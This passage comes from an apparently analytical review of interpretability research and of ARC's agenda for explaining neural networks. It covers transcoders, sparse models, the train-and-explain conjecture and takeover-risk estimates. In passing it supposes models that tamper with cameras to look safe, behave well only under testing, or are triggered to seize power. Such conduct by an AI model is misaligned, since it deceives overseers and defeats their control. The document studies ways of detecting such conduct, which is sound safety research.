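To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then correct the replacement by adding back the transcoder's error at each layer and fixing the attention at its values in the original model. The replacement matches the original's output exactly only because of these corrections. From the corrected replacement, they draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to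 features for saying the first letter of each word, and these lead to a feature for saying "DAG".

For the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence in an average graph came through features and 39% through the corrections, which have no explanation. The full graphs are too big to read, so Ameisen and colleagues usually cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten. This loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, and the reduced graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

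Fixing the attention pattern also leaves out how the model computes it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active on the correct option, but did not show how the model recognised that option as correct. In companion case studies on the same model, Anthropic's researchers judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this share hard to quantify precisely. Even the successful graphs explained only part of the computation.

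A graph with 50 nodes is a short account of one answer, but it depends on a transcoder that is much larger than the model. Suppose a cross-layer transcoder for the Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion weights had two million features, spread evenly over the model's 26 layers. Each feature would need 2,304 numbers for reading and another 2,304 for every layer it writes to. That makes about 67 billion numbers, or 26 times the size of the model.

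Some of those features may be unnecessary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a study of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, finds that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that units already in the model are almost as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features. These findings support Cammarata's view that neurons are readable as they are, and an explanation built from them would need no separate dictionary of features. However, Ameisen and colleagues got substantially better results from transcoders than from neurons on all their measures.

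Explanations of single prompts are also hard to combine into an explanation of the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature covered only some. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. Some connections between the transcoder's features are the same for every prompt, and these could in principle explain the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues could interpret some of these connections, including the ones for adding small numbers, but found most of them hard to understand. Interference between overlapping features obscures them, and the connections that pass through attention change from prompt to prompt.

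### Models trained to have few connections

Researchers can train a model to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling it after training. The small circuits that encouraged Leo Gao come from such models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

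Researchers compared sparse language models with ordinary ones on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still perform well when everything else was held at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

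The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened the string, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts a matching mark.

A circuit for closing nested lists has 7 nodes and 4 connections. It measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the model did fail on longer lists, so the explanation predicted behaviour on new inputs. It may also apply in part to ordinary models, because those of similar ability made the same mistake.

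Gao and colleagues describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, which is the main disadvantage, and as unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. For a model of a given size, fewer nonzero weights make the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models can have smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

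A sparse model has a description much shorter than its full list of weights. When one weight in a thousand is nonzero, recording its position takes about 11 bits and recording its value takes 16, so 27 bits replace the 16,000 that a thousand weights would otherwise take. But training forced the other weights to be zero, so ordinary models may not compress as well. A sparse model is also much bigger than the circuits found in it. The four main components of the circuit that handles quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine. An account of the whole model would also have to explain the other 32.

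*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain weights one at a time. It found explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not of the weights in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues are trying to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activity at each layer. Their results are preliminary.

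### Splitting the weights into parts

A more direct way to look for a short explanation is to divide an ordinary model's weights into simple parts, favouring divisions that need few parts at a time. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed this approach, based on the minimum description length principle. Bushnaq and colleagues, at Goodfire and elsewhere, have since applied a version of it to a language model with 67 million weights, dividing the 28 million that are not in its vocabulary tables.

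In this method, each part is a simple grid of weights made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. The parts for a layer add up to approximately the layer's original grid. A separate network estimates how necessary each part is for each token. Training then turns down the unnecessary parts, by random amounts or by the amounts that most change the model's output, and penalises any resulting change in that output. It also penalises using many parts for a token, and using the same part for too many tokens.

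Turning the parts down in many combinations prevents the method from producing a lookup table. Otherwise, it could reproduce the model's outputs perfectly by creating a separate part for every training example and treating all the others as unnecessary. When unnecessary parts may be left on, thousands of such parts interfere with one another and ruin the output.

The method ended up with about 10,000 parts in use across the model, and a typical token needed 205 of them. The table shows how well the model worked with different parts switched on. The last column gives the share of the original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

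| Parts switched on | Loss | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary parts, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Necessary parts only | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts rated above 0.5 for necessity | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the necessary parts typically lowers the probability of the right token by about a fifth. For an explanation of a whole model, this compares well with the 10% recovered for GPT-4, where a dictionary replaced only one layer, but the two models are very different.

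The necessary parts are a short description of what happens at one token. Each part takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its grid, so 205 parts take between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or about 1–3% of the 28 million weights. All 10,000 parts together take between 15 and 38 million numbers, roughly as many as there are weights. This result about length is closer to ARC's view than to the optimists', although the method was not meant to minimize the length of the full list, and a better code for the parts might shorten it.

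The number of parts seems to reflect something about the model. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the room for parts from half to four times the original amount, and the method used 6,500 to 7,000 parts every time. (These runs counted parts by a slightly different rule.) But transcoders used more features whenever they had room for more.

The division between necessary and unnecessary parts is less secure. Bushnaq and colleagues used a program to search for the most damaging way to turn down the unnecessary parts. The KL divergence from the model's original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. At 40, the output bears almost no relation to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good explanation has to survive every such attack, because a search can exploit random interference that hardly ever matters in practice. The proofs about small networks had a similar problem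 with small errors that might all add up.

Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that the number of parts used is only a proxy for how simple the computation is. They have not fully explained how the parts interact through neurons, and they know of no general way to measure how simple a part is.

### Poor tools or incompressible networks

Optimists can reply that all these shortfalls come from poor tools, and that better ones will find shorter and more complete explanations. Some of the best evidence for this comes from artificial data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which researchers generated activity by adding together a few directions from a known set of 3,200, so every example had a short description. Two common kinds of sparse autoencoder reproduced about 67% of the variation but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Another kind found 99.9% of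 them. The data was unrealistically simple because the directions were unrelated to one another, but the experiment shows that a tool can miss a short description even when one exists.

In a transformer trained on chess games, simple classifiers could read the position of the pieces from the model's activity with a score of 0.98, while the best dictionaries scored 0.85. The dictionaries missed some information that was present in a simple form.

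Delisle and Tan found that dictionaries trained from different random starts chose different combinations of items to reproduce the dominant direction, because many combinations do so equally well. On average, 47 of the 50 items that seemed most important in one dictionary had no counterpart in another. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 items in the affected models reappeared in dictionaries trained from different starts. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside that direction fell from 33% to about 22% with the same number of active items. In the other models they tested, it fell by less than 5%, so this fault in the tools accounts for little of what those dictionaries miss.

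The sceptics can cite the part of the error that stays constant as dictionaries grow, and the stored facts that no explanation can leave out. Ameisen and colleagues think some of their transcoder's errors arise because it has too few features to cover every concept in the model. Adding a feature for every rare fact would reduce the errors but make the explanation longer. A large remaining error is therefore compatible with both views, and deciding between them requires knowing how many bits it takes to reduce that error.

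One way to tell the views apart is to plot the loss in performance against the total length of the explanation, including its dictionary, as methods improve. If new methods explain more without making the explanation longer, the old methods were inadequate. Delisle and Tan's correction for Qwen meets this condition, because it adds only one direction to the dictionary. If many different methods reach a point where explaining more takes about as many extra bits as storing the missing information directly, that would be evidence of incompressible content.

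Researchers can also replace the remainder with random noise that has the same statistical properties. If the model performs just as well with the noise, the remainder is probably unstructured detail. If it performs worse, the remainder contains structure the tool missed. Early results of a related test conflict. Engels and colleagues cite a finding that a dictionary's errors harm a model more than random changes of the same size. They also cite later work that found no such difference when the random changes resembled the differences between real examples of the model's activity.

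The clearest test would use a large network in which researchers had planted a known set of algorithms and a known number of random facts. A good tool should recover the algorithms and leave a remainder about as large as the facts. If it leaves much more, the remainder it leaves in a real model isn't evidence that the model is incompressible. The experiments with artificial directions and chess positions are partial versions of this test for sparse autoencoders. Researchers have tested the methods that split weights into parts against planted mechanisms only in toy networks.

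## Whether explanations can be found as cheaply as networks are trained

A network can have a short explanation that is too hard for anyone to find in practice. Training the 432-weight network takes little computation, but ARC's researchers have studied it at length and still can't account for its accuracy. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the organisation's work is based on two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. He considers the second much riskier.

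His evidence for the second bet is the history of mathematics. Working by hand, mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated patterns in the form of trained networks, and Christiano hopes it can find their explanations too. The comparison is encouraging but loose. The patterns people notice may be easier to explain than most, and even then the explanation can take much longer than the discovery. Chebyshev noticed his bias among the primes in 1853, but the standard account dates from 1994.

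### Searching for both at once

In his 2022 argument for ARC, Christiano first assumes that someone has defined explanations precisely enough for a computer to score them. Finding an explanation is then a search problem, like training, and we can compare how much computation the two searches take.

Suppose first that both searches are blind, trying one string of bits after another. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, so finding a particular network of *n* bits takes up to 2^*n* tries. Finding an explanation no longer than the network takes no more tries. An explanation ten bits longer takes about a thousand times as many, and one twice as long takes the square of the number. If many settings of the weights do the job equally well, the search for a network ends sooner. To be found in as few tries, the explanation then has to be no longer than the number of bits of optimisation, which may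 be far fewer than the bits in the weights.

A local search is closer to real training. It starts from some network, tries small random changes and keeps those that lower the loss. The search for explanations can keep up only if, at every step, a good explanation of the old network can be turned into a good explanation of the new one by a change that takes no more bits to specify than the change to the network. If the search picks the best of a thousand possible changes to the network, its choice takes about 10 bits to specify. About 10 bits must then also be enough to specify the change to the explanation, so that about a thousand tries will find it.

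Surprise accounting gives some reason to expect this, since picking one change out of a thousand creates only about 10 bits of coincidence to explain. But a series of small repairs may not lead to a good explanation. For example, a network might memorise a table of sums and then gradually develop a rule for adding. An explanation that began as a description of the table could grow very long, patch by patch. Replacing it with the rule would make it short again, but a search for small repairs might never find such a large change.

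Gradient descent leaves a bigger gap in the argument. It calculates which way to move every weight at once, so it can reach in thousands of steps a network that a blind search would never find. We can therefore no longer compare how much computation the two searches need by counting the possibilities. A search for explanations can use the same shortcut only if the score improves gradually as an explanation gets better. In some problems it doesn't. On a combination lock, for example, a guess with nine of the ten digits right fails as completely as any other wrong guess. Christiano acknowledged that gradient descent is more complicated to analyse, but thought it very plausible that an argument for local search would carry over.

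The Game of Life then led him to compare amounts of computation instead of lengths. This left the claim that explanations can be found with little computation as a conjecture.

Christiano also argued that AI safety would face a more serious problem if explanations took too much computation to find. Suppose a model can either keep people safe or tamper with the cameras so that they look safe. Overseers need an efficient way to tell these actions apart. If there is none, training won't produce a program that can do it, even if every training example is labeled perfectly. He thought this problem was so similar to finding explanations that an argument that the actions can be told apart efficiently would probably also show how to find explanations.

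One of Christiano's test cases comes from number theory. If *n* is prime, then *a*^(*n*−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*, for every *a* that isn't a multiple of *n*. A quick test for primes checks this for a few values of *a*. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every *a* that shares no factor with it. Numbers can therefore pass for two different reasons, which this test can't distinguish, though mathematicians have since devised fast tests that can. Christiano wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could turn the original test into one that makes the distinction. An automatic explainer would have to take this sort of step without a mathematician's help.

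### The "train and explain" conjecture

The basic matching sampling principle claims only that good advice exists. In 2025 ARC added a version in which an algorithm has to find the advice within a time limit. Let *T* be the training algorithm, which turns a random seed *s* into a network's weights. The seed fixes the starting weights and the choice of training data at each step. The conjecture is that for every *T* there is an explaining algorithm *E*, which turns the same seed into advice, with

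Time(*E*) ≤ *O*(Time(*T*)).

As before, the estimator 𝔾 must be mechanistic and take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network. With *E*'s advice, it must satisfy

𝔼_*c*,*s*[(𝔾(*T*(*s*), *E*(*s*), *c*, ε) − 𝔼_*x*[*M*_*T*(*s*)(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² 𝔼_*c*,*s*[Var_*x*[*M*_*T*(*s*)(*c*, *x*)]].

This is the earlier accuracy condition, now averaged over training runs as well as contexts, so the explainer can fail on a few seeds and still meet it. The advice has no separate length limit, but *E*'s running time limits how much it can write.

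The conjecture allows a different explainer for every training algorithm, so it is still an existence claim, though now about a method rather than a single piece of advice. Someone would have to invent an explainer for gradient descent on a given network design, and could then use it on every such training run.

ARC's results on random networks count as solved cases of this version, but only because nothing has to be explained. The "training" algorithm just returns random numbers, so the explainer has no time for interesting work, and the advice can be empty. The first case with real learning is a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second set of weights. ARC wants an algorithm that reads the full record of training and produces the advice in time proportional to the record's length.

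The advice for that network consists of tables of a polynomial's coefficients. The polynomial approximates a sum of the hidden layer's outputs, each multiplied by a second-layer weight, so each coefficient is also a sum weighted by the second-layer weights. When training adjusts one of these weights, every coefficient changes in proportion to the adjustment. Recalculating all the tables the obvious way would still take longer than the training step, because the tables for higher powers have many more entries than the input has numbers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) nevertheless believes that it can learn the tables in parallel with training. It has no comparable method for networks in which every layer learns, and it expects updating the advice at each training step to be much more difficult than its work on random networks.

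If the explainer takes as long as training, the total computing doubles. ARC describes this as an alignment tax of 100% and calls it "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". A company with a fixed amount of computing could use only half of it to train its model, while a competitor that skipped the explanation could use it all. Matolcsi wrote that, during his time at ARC, it hoped for a budget that was an affordably small percentage of the training cost. The formal conjecture is looser than either, because *O* allows any constant factor. It would be satisfied by an explainer that took a hundred times as long as training, which is a tax of 10,000% that no company would accept.

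### Programs that hide how they work

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that anyone could find these explanations by studying finished networks. An obfuscator is a program that rewrites other programs so that they behave as before but are hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a strong form of this. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, then nobody with a realistic amount of computing can tell from the rewritten code which of the two it came from. Mike Winer, an ARC researcher, writes that most cryptographers believe such obfuscation is possible. (He describes it as hiding everything except the program's input-output behaviour, which is somewhat stronger than the standard definition.)

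Suppose someone obfuscates a network that has a short explanation. The new code still has an explanation, which consists of the original network, that network's explanation and the random numbers the obfuscator used. Anyone who has all three can rerun the obfuscator and confirm that it produces the same code, but no efficient method can recover them from the code alone. The objection therefore concerns only how much computation it takes to find the advice, and does not count against the no-coincidence principle or the basic matching sampling principle.

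ARC's answer is to watch the training process and record each new piece of structure as it enters the weights. Someone who saw the original network and the random numbers used to obfuscate it already has what the finished code hides, which is why the explainer in the conjecture gets the same seed as the training algorithm. Similarly, Wu and colleagues claim that mechanistic estimates can match any other method, provided that the estimator has access to the training history or to whatever process selected the weights. They expect to need this access both for trained networks and for networks that an adversary has chosen.

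Winer describes how watching a model train might help with safety. Whenever the model learns a fact, the explainer adds it to the advice. The fact may be about the world, such as that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer, or it may be a rule of thumb, such as which moves to consider in a certain kind of Go position. If the model later caused harm using a fact no human knew, the estimator would have that fact too, and its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe should rise. Winer thinks nobody could realistically recover all these facts from the finished weights, but an explainer could probably collect them during training. He loosely agrees with people who describe this as training a second model that is known to be honest.

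Obfuscation is a worst case, and ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything. Researchers worked out how small networks do modular addition largely from the finished weights. But the objection still rules out a method that is guaranteed to work on every finished network, and ARC wants methods that would work even on a model that behaves well only while it is being tested. Watching a network train may not be enough either. A complete record of training contains all the information there is, but each step changes nearly every weight by a tiny amount, and the structure could be as hard to recognise in those changes as in the finished weights.

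### Models whose early training nobody watched

Companies often make a new model by training an old one further. As Matolcsi understood it in 2025, ARC's plans could fail if ARC finished its method and a company was still building on a base model from years earlier. He thought ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

In principle, ARC doesn't have to watch the original training run. If the company kept the training program, the seed and the data, the explainer could repeat the training and watch that instead, using the compute of one extra training run. In practice, a company may not have kept everything, and large runs spread over many chips rarely repeat exactly, because rounding errors depend on the order in which the chips add up their results. Copies of the weights saved during training would be a partial record, but it is unclear how many an explainer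 would need. People who download a model's published weights usually have no record of its training.

Researchers could still try to explain such models by studying the finished weights with sparse autoencoders and similar tools, but they would lose whatever protection against hidden structure comes from watching the training.

A language model spends most of its training learning to predict text, before anyone trains it for the tasks that matter for safety. During this phase, an explainer that starts at the beginning of training can only explain why the model predicts text well. Its explanation has to be general enough for later training to turn it into an explanation of any specific behaviour. Matolcsi accepts that this is possible in theory, since the model's own abilities carry over in the same way, but he finds it daunting.

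### Apples, the Moon and gravity

Matolcsi's main worry about computation is that an explainer might waste it on the wrong things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has never connected them. An explanation that derives both from gravity is shorter and, by most standards, better than one that lists them separately. A score that rewards good explanations could therefore push the explainer to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model doesn't contain. This could take far more computation than training the model did, and the explainer might run out of time before it reached anything connected with deception.

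The obvious remedy is to explain only the model's thinking and not its picture of the world, but Matolcsi doubts that the two can be separated. Some safety questions also depend on the picture of the world, such as how likely the model is to encounter a signal that would trigger it to seize power. The model's thinking probably contains as many unexplained quirks as human psychology does, so the explainer could waste its budget there too. Another remedy is to explain only what the model understands, but it is hard to say what that means, and it seems to mean nothing for a network that finds the second-largest number in a sequence.

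ARC also considered working backwards from a judgment about catastrophe. Suppose a weaker but trusted model, given a very long time to think, can reliably judge whether a stronger model's action would be catastrophic. One could join the two models and try to explain why the trusted model almost never classifies an action as catastrophic. The search for an explanation would start from the trusted model's output and work back to the parts of the stronger model that affect it. Matolcsi says ARC had no actual plan for this backward step.

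One early response to Matolcsi was that gradient descent already divides effort sensibly. Without special instructions, a network trained this way memorises "Obama" after "Barack" but learns a general pattern for falling fruit. A score for explanations might lead to the same choices if it followed training closely enough. Matolcsi replied that training succeeds because it favours simple ways to predict the data. An explainer has a harder job because it must reliably uncover deception even when doing so makes nothing simpler, while ignoring countless other details that matter just as little to performance.

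Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer seems to need any such division. The advice now has to cover all the structure the network has learned, whatever questions people ask later, and the estimator handles unstructured details.

For purely computational tasks, this answers much of the objection. The estimator has to be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computing. Estimating a chess program's results, for example, doesn't require a complete theory of chess.

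The example of apples and the Moon is different because it involves facts about the world, and Christiano concedes that ARC still has to decide which of these to model. He expects the predictor he would train for this to learn at least as much about the world as the model could have. Its training rewards accurate predictions, not elegant theories, so it doesn't specifically reward rediscovering gravity. The greater danger is that the predictor would miss something the model had learned.

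The reply also assumes that the explainer has enough resources to capture all of a network's structure. If it doesn't, it must still choose what to leave out, which is the problem Matolcsi raised. The answer to his objection therefore depends on the conjecture that finding explanations takes about as much compute as training. Christiano acknowledges that the change makes ARC's agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond in detail.

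### Writing structure down as advice

An explainer that watches training also needs a way to record what it sees. In a simple example from Winer, the task is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2^30, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. With no advice, an estimator can check some of the numbers and assume that the other scores cancel out on average.

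Suppose we add one line of advice, that doubling a number always reverses its score because it adds another factor of 2. About two-thirds of the numbers can then be grouped into pairs of a number and its double, whose scores cancel exactly. The estimator has to handle only the remaining third.

Nobody knows what the corresponding lines would be for a trained network. Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC has no catalogue of the types of structure and no good way to encode them. ARC also does not fully understand what an estimator should do once someone has pointed out a structure.

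His best guess is that the advice should be a kind of compression that describes a family of networks in which the trained one is typical, as sophistication does for strings. The description must also be quick to use. Under ARC's 2025 definition, a program is efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can rebuild it in time proportional to its length and then run it.

Finding such a compression may be much harder than using one. A pseudorandom generator, for example, expands a short seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. Nobody could recover the seed from the string alone in a reasonable time, but someone who watched the string being generated would already know the seed. This is another reason to watch training. However, a real training run doesn't produce a convenient compression of the network's structure, and ARC said in 2025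 that it was unclear whether an explainer running alongside training would have time to find one.

Winer suspects a connection here that ARC doesn't yet understand. A reliable description of a network's structure may require watching the network being created, and the description may itself be a list of programs that recreate the network, like the series he proposes for AlphaZero. He admits that many of these thoughts are half-baked, which he attributes to ARC not fully understanding any non-trivial problem of this type. He writes that finding good examples in simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

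## Whether a theory-first programme can pay off in time and deserves funding

Despite these difficulties, Paul Christiano passed up other work in AI safety in August 2026 to lead ARC again. In *Returning to ARC* he estimates a 20–30% chance that, before anyone builds broadly superhuman AI, existing alignment and control methods will no longer let people get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. People would then need a different approach, and he thinks they would have months or years to find it, not decades. He considers ARC's research the most promising single backup plan for that case.

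### The bet in numbers

Christiano considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to ARC's second bet, that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Even if both bets are right, ARC could run out of time. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of models trained on real-world data, automatically and efficiently, and to use them to answer questions that sampling can't answer.

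Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%. That is 0.4 percentage points, or a fiftieth of the risk. He doesn't show how he gets there, but we can split the estimate into three factors:

new risk = old risk × (1 − *p* × *c* × *f*),

where *p* is the chance that ARC succeeds, *c* is the fraction of that chance that would be lost if ARC didn't do the work now, and *f* is the fraction of takeover risk that success would remove. A reduction of a fiftieth with *p* = 10% requires *c* × *f* = 20%. For example, success might remove half the risk, and 40% of the chance of success might depend on ARC working now. Christiano also counts some smaller benefits, so his own values could be a little lower. The table shows what happens when one factor changes.

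| Assumption | *p* | *c* | *f* | Risk falls from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values that reproduce Christiano's example | 10% | 40% | 50% | 19.6% |
| ARC is twice as likely to succeed | 20% | 40% | 50% | 19.2% |
| Success removes only a quarter of the risk | 10% | 40% | 25% | 19.8% |
| Others would probably do the work in time anyway | 10% | 10% | 50% | 19.9% |
| ARC is a tenth as likely to succeed | 1% | 40% | 50% | 19.96% |

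The size of the reduction also depends on the starting risk. With the values in the first row, someone who puts the risk of takeover at 5% should expect ARC to reduce it by only 0.1 percentage points.

Christiano thinks few other options compare with a one-fiftieth reduction in risk. He argues that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some would succeed and the risk would be much lower. If fifty projects each removed a fiftieth of whatever risk remained, a 20% risk would fall to about 7.3%. This works only if the projects don't all fail for the same reason. Christiano thinks much current alignment research could fail together, because a lot of it depends on being able to steer how models generalise by adjusting their training. Very capable models may instead learn to do whatever training is most likely to reward, however developers set up the details. He expects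 ARC's methods to work even then, which would make ARC a useful addition to a portfolio of projects even if its own odds of success are low.

There are arguments for both a lower and a higher value of *f*. Christiano himself gives one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle control superhuman AI, but that developers will apply them badly and lose control anyway. In that case, better use of ordinary methods might do more good than a new theory. One commenter thought he was too generous to those methods, arguing that they have not aligned today's models and that none of the techniques companies use has a chance of working on much more capable ones. If so, the backup plan is more likely to be needed, and *f* is higher.

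Another commenter doubted that explaining a model's computation would be enough, because the same action can be helpful in one setting and manipulative in another, depending on what people wanted and on other facts that aren't in the weights. An explanation doesn't determine which of these differences matter. Christiano agrees that ARC's estimator would never report that a model is "trying" to take over. Someone would instead use it to estimate how likely an investigation of an incident is to find something horribly wrong, and that probability should jump when the model starts a takeover attempt. This would miss a takeover so thorough that no investigation could detect it. Christiano thinks such estimates would still provide most of what ARC wants, though he calls them "far from bulletproof".

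### A bridge begun from both shores

David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025, puts the ambitious plan's chance of success at about 0%. His colleagues usually said 10–20%. He left because of his doubts, most of which are about how much work remains rather than any proof that the plan is impossible. He compares ARC to people building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another paving the road in New York. The bricklaying represents studying tiny networks, and the paving represents discussing how to use explanations that nobody has yet defined.

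Matolcsi knows that 0% sounds overconfident. He says the stakes are so high that if he had adopted even a small probability out of modesty, he would have had to keep working at ARC, so he went with his own view of the research. This is a reasonable way to choose a job, but it makes his figure less useful to a funder, who needs to know whether he would say one in a hundred or one in a million.

Since he left, ARC has stated the matching sampling principle, proved that it can beat sampling on wide random networks, and explained a trained network with ten weights. ARC plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The five components of this plan that Winer listed in June 2026 help show how much of it these results cover.

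| Component | State of the work |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation | Several for random problems, including wide random networks |
| Tools that detect structure during training and turn it into advice | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real-world data | Little work so far, but specific technical questions to start from |
| A mathematical definition of the behaviour to aim for | Very little recent work |
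| A way to detect good results produced for the wrong reasons (optional) | No precise conjecture, and mostly on hold |

The third component was Matolcsi's greatest worry. Winer's approach uses samples to learn about the data, but works out mechanically what the network does with it. Suppose a network squares its input, and the inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 1. Squaring *T* samples and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of 6/*T*. Using the same samples to estimate the mean, then calculating the average square from the formula for a normal distribution, reduces the error to about 4/*T* for large *T*. Winer sees nothing deep in such cases, and real text is far more complicated than a normal distribution. But they show how an estimator can use samples of the data without relying on samples of the network's behaviour.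 He thinks this division is safe because training has optimised the network to look good to people, perhaps even to fool them, while nothing has optimised nature to do so.

The fourth component is the furthest from finished. An estimator of catastrophes needs a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs or their effects on the world. Winer leans towards an AI that follows the user's current preferences and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. It would then have to distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better. He considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and expects it to be years before ARC can test methods for it.

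ARC has therefore extended the bridge mainly from the side where it was already building. This is real progress on well-defined problems, but it doesn't refute Matolcsi, whose doubts were about the middle of the bridge. ARC does not yet have one method that explains several small networks doing different tasks. Matolcsi said that if it found one, he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" and would hope that it could extend to more realistic cases.

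His 0% also applies only to the full plan. He sees a decent chance that ARC will discover a useful technique along the way, as interpretability researchers did with sparse autoencoders. An ARC researcher who replied to him thought the strongest argument for the agenda rested on an outcome between these two, a formal theory of heuristic arguments that worked convincingly on neural networks. The researcher thought such a theory would probably be useful for something, even if the present plan for using it failed. Matolcsi replied that the theory would still have to deal with facts learned from data.

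### How soon failure would show

Christiano sees a significant probability that, if ARC is going to fail, it will find out within six to twelve months, between February and August 2027. He considers this a strength of the current agenda. The plan Matolcsi criticised was still vague, while the present one is bolder and easier to prove wrong. Christiano has also said ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

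A quick answer makes the programme cost less, because people can stop funding it and move to other work. The more reliably failures show early, the more a year without obvious failure should raise confidence in the programme. If the chance of success starts at Christiano's 10% and half of all failures would become obvious within a year, then a year without obvious failure raises the chance to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%. If only a tenth of failures would become obvious that soon, the chance rises to 11%.

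The second case is a real possibility, because an open-ended research programme can respond to a setback by changing its goal. ARC has already replaced a limit on the length of explanations with a limit on computation, and surprise accounting with the accuracy of estimates. It had good reasons for both changes, but the changes make it harder for an outsider to tell when an approach has failed. The small trained networks in *AlgZoo* offer a firmer test, since anyone can check whether a method predicts their accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. A funder and ARC could agree in advance on how many of these networks ARC should be able to explain by August 2027.

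### Less time, but faster research

ARC has to finish before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete, so the pace of AI progress affects its chances. METR, which tests AI models and began as a team within ARC, measures this pace by models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original measurements, horizons doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that continues, they will grow eightfold in a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

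The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size makes little difference to ARC's timetable, because at one doubling every four months it amounts to less than five months of progress.

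AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a METR study at Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Tom Davidson writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that he now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner than before. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

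If AI development runs twice as fast, a project that seemed to have five years has two and a half. ARC keeps its original chance of finishing only if its research also doubles in speed. ARC is trying to do this by automating its work. Its researchers already use AI extensively, and Christiano is hiring someone to automate as much as possible.

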